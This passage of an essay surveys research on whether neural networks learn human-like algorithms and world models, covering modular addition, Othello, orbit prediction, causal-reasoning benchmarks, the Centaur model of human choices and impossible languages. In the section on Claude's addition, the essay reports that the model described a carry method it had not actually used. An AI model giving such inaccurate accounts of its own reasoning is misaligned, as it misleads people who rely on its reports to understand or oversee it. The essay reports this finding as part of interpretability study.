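In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a scale that, like a clock, starts again after the last number, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with no information that 50 comes after 49.

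The network learned to treat numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°, its method would add 9 and 5 like this:

1. It represents 9 by the cosine and sine of 270°, which are 0 and −1, and 5 by those of 150°, which are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. It combines them using cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and a similar formula for the sine. This gives 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
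3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
4. It gives the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. The network separates them by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On a clock with speed 14, each step moves the hand 14 times as far, or about 45°. The main network in the study used speeds of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores −2.0. (The cosine rises and falls like a wave as the hand goes round, so researchers usually describe this as adding with waves.)

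When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five waves, the network did no better than guessing, but when they deleted all the others instead, it did slightly better than with nothing deleted. They also worked out from the connection strengths how the network multiplies and combines the waves. Their work is one of the most complete accounts of an algorithm that a network learned.

The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly got nearly all of the others right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Inside, the network changed gradually. It first memorised the training sums, then built up the clock method alongside them. Its test score jumped only near the end, as training removed the memorised answers, so for a while the score greatly understated what the network had learned.

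Similar waves occur in networks that do more than add two given numbers. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small network that adds numbers or variables that stand for them. One part of the network fetches the values, and another adds them using waves, in the same way for numbers and variables. Marcus said in 2020 that he would count it as a victory for symbols if a network's parts matched variables, values and operations. This network comes close, although it performs only one simple operation.

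According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Meta's large language model Llama-3.1-8B also uses waves to compute sums, in a group of 28 units. It uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cycles such as the months. Asked which month comes six months after August, for example, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert this to February. The researchers had to edit the units' activity strongly to change the answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

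### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. To see what each feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the model used two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59.

One route estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other works out only the last digit. Its features respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and they favour answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough because anything from 91 to 99 would lead to the same answer.

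The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. A journal that began in 1960 publishes its 36th volume in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Claude predicted the year in a citation to such a journal, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model add, and that the model reuses it in other text that requires addition.

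When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the tracing again showed the two routes. Claude probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, while training on correct answers shaped how it adds, so the two need not match.

What a model writes about its reasoning can still affect its answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model received its own worked solutions to 100 additions, cut off at various points. It answered 19% correctly when it had two-thirds of the working and 89% when it had all of it. The model used these steps to reach its answer, whereas Claude wrote its explanation after answering.

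### How people add

Hardly anyone adds hours by multiplying cosines, as the network does. To find the time 5 hours after 9 o'clock, a person would probably count forwards, or add 9 and 5 to get 14 and subtract 12. Described very broadly, both methods wrap round at the end of the cycle, but their steps have almost nothing else in common.

Claude's method is closer to the way people add. Like many people, it seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, and the schoolbook method also starts with the last digits. The main difference is that neither of Claude's routes has a separate step for carrying. Claude uses the estimate to choose between 85 and 95 instead. But people don't always use the schoolbook method in their heads. To add 36 and 59, some would add 60 to 36 and take away 1, and many could reject 94 at once because 6 + 9 ends in 5.

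Mistakes might help to distinguish the methods. For 36 + 59, someone who forgets to carry will answer 85, while a poor estimate could give either 85 or 105. If people who add quickly are ten too high about as often as ten too low, they may be estimating as Claude does. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models, inferring that a model lost a carry if a digit is one too low and added an unneeded carry if it is one too high. This assumes that the model otherwise adds correctly. Since a low estimate and a lost carry would both give 85, researchers also need evidence from inside the model.

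### A game board inside a network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out who owns each square from a list of moves therefore requires replaying the game from the start.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million such lists, made from random legal moves. It learned only to predict legal next moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. Its error rate on games with that opening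 was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Next they altered the network's activity so that the probe classified a white disc as black. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, although the list of moves it was given had not changed, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

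Simpler probes had failed at first, which left some doubt about how much of the result the successful probe had computed itself. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed that doubt. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a simple weighted sum is enough if the probe classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This encoding suits the network's task because whether a move is legal depends on whose turn it is.

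Later studies found representations of the board in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they represented the board in very similar ways. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned several versions of the rules at once, and edits based on how a network represented the board in one version also worked in another.

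The network does not follow the rules perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises to about 7% during a game. Networks trained on real games do worse. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and it had an error rate of 5.17%. According to Cao and colleagues, later work showed that a network trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. Games between people are closer to human experience, but the network learned the board less reliably from them, perhaps because there were far fewer of them and good players avoid many legal positions.

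In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the board even the better networks represent. They took networks that already predicted moves and trained them to draw the board too. The drawings often had discs of the wrong colour, but the legal moves on the drawn board were often correct. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. What they learned still helped with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

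These results answer part of the challenge from Lake and colleagues by showing that a network can learn a usable model of a small world from prediction alone. Andrew Ng went further in 2023, citing the Othello network as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a model of the board and uses it, but points out that a system can reason well with one model and still have no way to acquire another. Lake and colleagues were interested in learners that build a new model within minutes, whereas the Othello network needed millions of games to learn one board.

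### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, which depends on the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the two bodies and the distance *r* between them:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *G* is a constant. The law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which ellipses do not describe. Vafa and colleagues used this history to test whether a network that predicts orbits learns the force that causes them.

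Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that already represented masses and distances in Newton's way should have learned this easily, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

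In a larger test, the researchers gave the network forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and speeds led to the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

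This is strong evidence that the network could not readily apply Newton's law to a new task, but weaker evidence about what it had learned, because it may have predicted orbits as Kepler did, without knowing the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed up this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They noticed that the original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, and had only partly learned which labels stood for nearby positions. They gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the positions during training so that the networks learned to handle errors in their own predictions.

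They then varied how many past positions a network received, and used probes to look for forces and for the measurements of an ellipse. A score of 1 means the probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions the network sees | Score for forces | Score for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Two positions are enough to calculate the planet's speed and direction, but the network needs something like the force to predict how these will change. Networks given more positions made better predictions, so choosing a network by its score would have meant choosing Kepler's method over Newton's.

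Liu and colleagues simplified the problem and relied on probes, which cannot show that the networks would use the forces in a new task. Probes also find only what researchers think to look for, and these researchers already knew Newton's law. Still, their results suggest that "does it have a world model?" is too coarse a question. The network given 100 positions had a good model of the shape of an orbit but no comparably precise model of what produces it. Only a model of what produces the orbit would be a causal model in Lake and colleagues' terms.

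### Tests of causal and physical reasoning

Researchers usually cannot look inside the leading commercial models, so they mostly test causal reasoning by asking questions and checking the answers. Suppose 60% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 40% of those who do not. The drug may still be useless if mainly the less seriously ill take it. A popular test called CLADDER therefore gives the model both some probabilities and a description of what causes what, then asks a yes-or-no question. A program generates the questions, so researchers can always make new ones that no model has memorised.

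Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5% right when it could reason first and 84.4% when it could not. The researchers then removed the background and the description of what causes what, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

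The program that writes the questions leaves clues in them. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about whether an action makes an outcome more likely. In another group, the wording of the question alone determines the answer. A random forest, a much simpler kind of learned model, got 87% right using clues such as question length and which probability was larger. Language models could have picked up the same clues, because thousands of CLADDER questions have been online since 2023. GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to details that should not matter. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

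Clarke and colleagues make a good case that a high score on CLADDER is not reliable evidence of formal causal reasoning, but the models may still have been reasoning in some way. A sensible respondent may fill in a missing part of a question with a reasonable guess, and the random forest's results show how much information is left to guess from. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by nine points.

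The researchers also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. OpenAI's models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. Oddly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, with or without reasoning. The prompt asked for one-word answers, so the test needs repeating with other prompts before we can conclude much about what the models can do.

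The evidence on physical reasoning is older. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed five models photographs of block towers from the PhysNet study and asked whether they would fall. People were right 66% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4V, did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also showed pictures of two colliding balls and asked how far the models agreed, from 0 to 100, that one ball would have gone through a gate if the other had not been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest. (CogGym, which the next section covers, provides newer comparisons with people.)

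Vafa and colleagues also tried their gravity problem on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the size of the force at the other 440. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that described them were simpler than the trained network's but still wrong. All three models can state Newton's law, so they apparently failed to recognise that it applied. Many people who learned the law at school might also fail, but the researchers did not test any.

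Gaps in physical knowledge can also look like failures to reason about beliefs. Tomer Ullman, one of Lake's coauthors, gave GPT-3.5 a story about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which many such mistakes disappeared once the story stated that the person could see the popcorn. The models could apparently keep track of the belief but did not infer that the person could see inside a transparent bag.

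### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Zednik expected computers to acquire algorithms like the brain's if they learned from the same world. The orbit networks are evidence against a simple version of this, because they learned from the same planets but represented them differently depending on how much of the past they were given. Studies of clock addition offer similar evidence. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that a change in training settings can lead networks to different mechanisms for the same sums, although it looks for a more abstract algorithm that they share. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves that a network uses to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, which depends partly on random starting strengths.

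Networks can also reach similar scores through different internal computations. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. A real-world equivalent is working out when Barack's wife was born from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. In some of the networks, a readout of the middle layers showed the equivalent of "Michelle" before the answer appeared. Another network, which had seen extra examples of certain facts as the second step of a question, did about as well on the test, but the equivalent of "Michelle" did not appear before the answer.

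The difference mattered when the researchers taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The networks that went through "Michelle" could combine a new first fact with an old second one, while the other network could not combine new facts with old ones. But even the better networks failed when the second fact was new, so they had not learned a fully general rule. The study covers only networks that use the same connections repeatedly, and other designs may behave differently. Within that limit, it provides a real example of two systems that give the same answers but work differently, which Block could only imagine.

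Whether a network meets the Algorithmic Similarity criterion therefore has to be judged for each task, and often it does so only partly. Claude recalls single-digit sums from memory, as people do, but apparently does not carry digits as we do. The Othello network keeps track of the board, as a player must, but nobody knows whether players represent it in the same form. For most of these tasks, the human process is less well understood than the network's. Psychologists can ask people whether they thought of Michelle, but Claude's account of its own addition shows that such reports need checking, and psychologists cannot delete the thought to see whether the answer changes.

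## 2022–2026: Learned models as scientific accounts of the mind

A person plays two slot machines that pay out at different rates. A standard psychological account of how people learn in this situation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, keeps an estimate *V* of each machine's value and corrects it after every play:

new *V* = *V* + *α* × (reward − *V*)

If *V* is 0.5 and the learning rate *α* is also 0.5, a win (counted as 1) raises *V* to 0.75 and a loss (counted as 0) lowers it to 0.25. The model then usually picks the machine with the higher value. It predicts the person's choices and is also a hypothesis about how the person makes them, by remembering one number per machine and moving it part of the way toward each new outcome. A psychologist can test this hypothesis by swapping the machines' payouts halfway through and checking whether people adapt at the speed that *α* implies.

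Predicting behaviour requires much less than explaining it. Someone who knows that a colleague nearly always orders the same lunch can predict tomorrow's order without knowing why. To explain an ability, a model has to identify something people do that affects their behaviour, and its predictions have to stay correct when an experimenter intervenes. Researchers have proposed trained networks as models of the mind in several fields, and critics first pressed this point hard in vision research.

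### Networks that predict the visual brain

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. For each recording site, they found the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the site's responses to some pictures, then tested it on others. The best network accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained, more than earlier models had. The researchers had trained it to recognise objects, without fitting its units to the brain. Among the many networks they compared, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the recordings better.

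Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues criticised this line of work, mainly for its method, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture, colour and background are correlated, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time, and when researchers tested networks this way, the networks often behaved quite unlike people.

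In the best-known example, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they went by the outline about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network trained on ImageNet. Ritter and colleagues had found that networks preferred shape to colour, but had not tested shape against texture. In another experiment, Gaurav Malhotra, Bowers and a colleague added a pixel to each training picture whose position indicated the category, and the networks learned to rely on the pixel instead of the object.

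In a commentary published with the article, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others replied that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network refutes only the hypothesis it represents. In another, DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a model of vision has to accept any image as input, as networks do, and that the field needs a common scheme for evaluating such models.

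Some of the failures have since shrunk. Geirhos's group raised their network's preference for shape from 22% to 81% by training it on pictures repainted in the styles of paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. In 2023 a very large Google network reached 87%. But the link that Yamins and colleagues found between a network's performance and its resemblance to the brain has not held for newer networks. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported in 2023 that as these networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting recordings from the same part of the monkey brain.

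Golan and his co-authors are right that the failure of some networks doesn't justify rejecting all of them. But Bowers's point about method is still correct, because without the altered pictures nobody would have known about the bias toward texture or been able to correct it.

### Centaur

The next large dispute was about a model of people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the record describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed.

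Binz and colleagues called the result Centaur. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of that number. Training took about five days on a single processor. It adjusted the new parameters only to improve predictions of participants' choices, not of the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood. A model that gives probability *p* to the choice the participant then makes scores −ln *p* on that choice. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 scores 1.61, so lower is better. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment, tested it on the other 10%, and then tried it on experiments outside the collection.

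| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the first row, Centaur's score means that it typically gave a 64% probability to the choice people made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. The second row covers a game about spaceships that another team had rewritten to be about magic carpets. The logic problems were based on a law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had excluded all logical reasoning from the training data. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

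The specialised models were at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted parameters such as the learning rate to all the training participants together, whereas psychologists normally fit them to each person separately. For the new tasks, they reused the parameters from the most similar old experiment. The score of 0.98 for three options is hardly better than guessing, which would score 1.10. The comparison fairly tests whether a model transfers to new people and tasks without adjustment, and Centaur clearly transfers better. It is less informative about which model best describes a given person.

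Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* weakens the evidence from brain scans by reporting similarly high agreement for models without Centaur's training. It also reports that other language models, given a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, in some cases predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

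### What Centaur leaves unexplained

The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do so many tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the proof covered in the next section, called prediction "a red herring" because the model was built without a theory of cognition.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this objection by asking what a theory rules out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall over time. An experiment that found either would count against the theory. A network like Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data, so its success with real data does not explain why human memory has the pattern it does. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur models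 behaviour but not cognition.

Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on a study in which participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in simple economic games. Like the participants, Centaur predicted the person much better, with 64% accuracy against 35% for the artificial player. So the trained model does not fit just any behaviour. But Orr and colleagues object to the method, which would presumably have produced a model that predicted artificial players if it had been applied to records of their play.

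Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so its behavior becomes wildly implausible when it is given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. According to Science (2025), critics have pointed out that it can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. Further training on suitable records could probably correct such mistakes, but it would not explain the human limits, because the model would only be reproducing them from the data, whereas a theory of memory should explain where they come from.

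Binz and colleagues claim less than some of these critics suggest. They describe a predictive model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say that turning Centaur into such a theory remains future work. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of the article claimed more.

### Using Centaur to improve a simpler model

Critics also complain that Centaur replaces one system we do not understand with another. Its makers answer that it can still help researchers find an understandable model, and they give an example.

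In an earlier study, participants chose between two products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90%. Binz and colleagues asked a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to describe how people were choosing. Its suggested explanation was that they picked the product with more approvals and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. The researchers turned this strategy into a small program and scored it on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. The program scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

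The gap meant people's choices could be predicted better than the program predicted them. The researchers therefore looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the program had not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product approved by fewer but better experts. This suggested that people blend counting approvals with trusting the best expert, rather than switching sharply between the two.

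Suppose only the 90% expert approves product A, while the 80% and 70% experts approve B. Counting approvals favours B by 2 to 1. A rule that gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 favours A by 1 to 0.75. A weighted average of the two rules favours A only if the second rule makes up more than 80% of it. When the researchers replaced the either-or rule with such an average, the score fell to 71.7, which made the new model as good as Centaur. A person can read the new model in a minute.

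Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) then automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Five times, a second language model received the current program and a list of the choices that program got wrong, and rewrote it. The finished programs averaged 80.7, and the best again scored 71.7.

This is the best reply to the charge of opacity, though both studies used the same experiment, for which the team already knew a good answer. Part of the objection still stands, because the small program provides the explanation, while Centaur shows how much of the behaviour is left to explain. That measure is useful only if Centaur bases its predictions on the same things that people respond to.

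### Does Centaur use the task?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the specialised models even without being told what the task was. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so earlier choices predict the next one well, whatever the experiment is about. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

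Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. In three separate conditions, they deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, or deleted everything except the participant's earlier keypresses. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions.

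The order to answer "J" is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's next choice, and the record showed that the participant had been pressing other keys, so anyone predicting that choice should also ignore the order. Deleting the instructions also leaves a good deal of information, since the record still describes each tree and the points it earned.

The result with keypresses alone is harder to answer. If Centaur can outperform a model of learning without any information about rewards, outperforming that model is poor evidence that Centaur has captured how people learn. But its predictions got worse in all three conditions, so it does make some use of the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar assessment in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. He thought the research programme survived, since Liu and Ding tested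 only four tasks, but that they had shifted the burden of proof.

Some later evidence favours Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine studies in which people read computer code and did tasks such as working out its output or rating its readability. Centaur matched their answers better than Llama did. It also gained more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on earlier answers. One would expect the opposite if its training had taught it only habits of response.

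### Letting the model play by itself

In all these tests, Centaur had the participant's real choices up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) examined how it behaves given only its own earlier choices. They illustrate the difference with a rule that repeats the last choice. If the better of two slot machines changes halfway through a game, the rule predicts a sensible player's choice correctly on almost every turn, but when it plays by itself it may never switch machines.

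Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted play in such a game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the change, and on some runs not at all. Llama adapted more convincingly. The player they had to match was a simulation based on the Rescorla–Wagner model, so this part of the study does not compare Centaur with people directly.

The other two tasks do. In one, people explore more with six choices left than with one, because they can still use what they learn, but Centaur showed no such effect. In the other, a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people, both by continuing to use an old rule and by failing to keep using the right one.

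Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game by itself and reported success. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and a statistical measure of its exploration was similar to theirs. The two teams compared different features of the same behaviour, so both results may be correct. But the game was designed to reveal how the remaining choices affect exploration, so a model that lacks this effect is missing something important.

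### CogGym

These disputes involve one model and a few tasks. In September 2026, Wu, Wang and a large group of colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Ullman, published a much broader comparison, *COGGYM*. They gave 50 AI models the same instructions, material and questions that people had received in 258 experiments from 100 papers. Most of the experiments concern common sense, such as who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants, or where a ball will go. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model scored well only if it answered as people had.

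The main measure is *R*², the square of the correlation between the average human answers and a model's average answers over ten runs. Suppose people rate the blame of three drivers at 20, 40 and 60 on average. Model ratings of 50, 60 and 70 would give an *R*² of 1, because they rise linearly with the human ratings, even though all three are higher. Ratings of 60, 50 and 70 would give an *R*² of 0.25, because the first two are in the wrong order. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues compared the share of people who chose each option with the share of runs in which the model chose it.

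Because *R*² doesn't reflect how harsh the ratings are overall, they also measured the distance between the distribution of human answers and the distribution a model predicted, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's *R*² | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| *R*² between groups of people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model's distance from people | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
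| Distance between groups of people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Wu and colleagues calculated the human figures by repeatedly splitting the participants in an experiment into two random halves, comparing the halves, and correcting for their smaller size. The figures indicate what a perfect model of the average person could achieve. A single person would normally score lower because individuals differ from the average, so the table does not show that the best model is less typical than any one person.

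The models tested date from April 2024 to April 2026 and do not include the strongest current ones. Larger models fitted human data better, but their fit improved much more slowly than their scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poorest fits were in physical reasoning, with an average *R*² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Intuitive physics was one of the two kinds of early knowledge that Lake and colleagues had wanted machines to have.

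In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Wu and colleagues found no sign that the models scored low because they answer better than people. People got 79% right and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. To check whether poor data explained the low scores, the team repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

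CogGym leaves out response times and any task in which the next question depends on the last answer, which excludes most learning experiments like those in Centaur's training data. A single *R*² also doesn't show how well a model reproduces the comparisons that many of the experiments were designed to test. Wu and colleagues point out that a model might correctly infer what someone wants but not how much effort it takes them to get it. Bowers would want to see those comparisons, and a model could in principle reach an *R*² of 0.93 without getting all of them right.

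*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) shows that people and language models can score about the same on a task while differing in the skills it requires. In the study's game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is different. People were right in about 61% of games, and the best language models did about as well. The researchers then measured separately how well players chose buttons and how well they drew conclusions from the results. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose buttons less well than people did.

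They then fitted one small model to both people and machines. One of its parameters, *β*, describes memory. When *β* is positive, evidence from *k* rounds ago has e^(−*βk*) times the weight of new evidence, so if *β* is 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago has 37% of its original weight. Longer reasoning moved the language models closer to people on such measures. These parameters still describe behaviour, but unlike *R*², they can help researchers decide what to look for inside a network or a person.

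### Possible and impossible languages

Orr and colleagues' question about what a theory rules out has a close parallel in linguistics. No known language makes a sentence negative by putting a particular word after the third word, whatever that word is. Such a rule would be easy to state, but the rules of real languages refer to phrases, not word positions. In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, these programs can't explain why people have only the possible kind.

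Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made several altered versions of a large body of English text and trained small GPT-2-type networks from scratch on each. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed part of it. One put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions.

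This refutes the claim that such networks learn everything equally well, but not all of the comparisons are informative. Any learner would have trouble with randomly shuffled sentences, because shuffling destroys most of the regularities. The counting rule is a better test, but Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had compared it with a version in which the marker stood right beside the verb. The networks may just learn a rule more easily when related items are close together. Testing whether they learn rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting would require comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker after a whole phrase, at a similar distance from the verb.

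Studies of other languages have given mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 languages and found that GPT-2 could mostly distinguish real languages from altered versions of them. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), who tested a wider set of languages and alterations, found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily. The evidence does not yet support a firm conclusion, even for this one type of small network.

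Even a clear result would show less about people than either side sometimes implies. If a network without any built-in grammar learned humanly possible languages more easily than impossible ones, people's preference for the possible ones could come from something more general than an innate grammar, such as difficulty connecting distant words. If the network learned both kinds equally well, people might have a bias that it lacks. But the missing languages could also be absent for other reasons, perhaps because they are awkward to speak or because no existing language could easily have changed into one.

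Researchers also do not know for certain what people cannot learn, since nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German-speaking adults real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that depended on counting words. The adults learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules. People may therefore learn an "impossible" rule as they would solve a puzzle, and a network that learns one could perform like them whether or not it uses a similar process.

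### Language models that write the explanation

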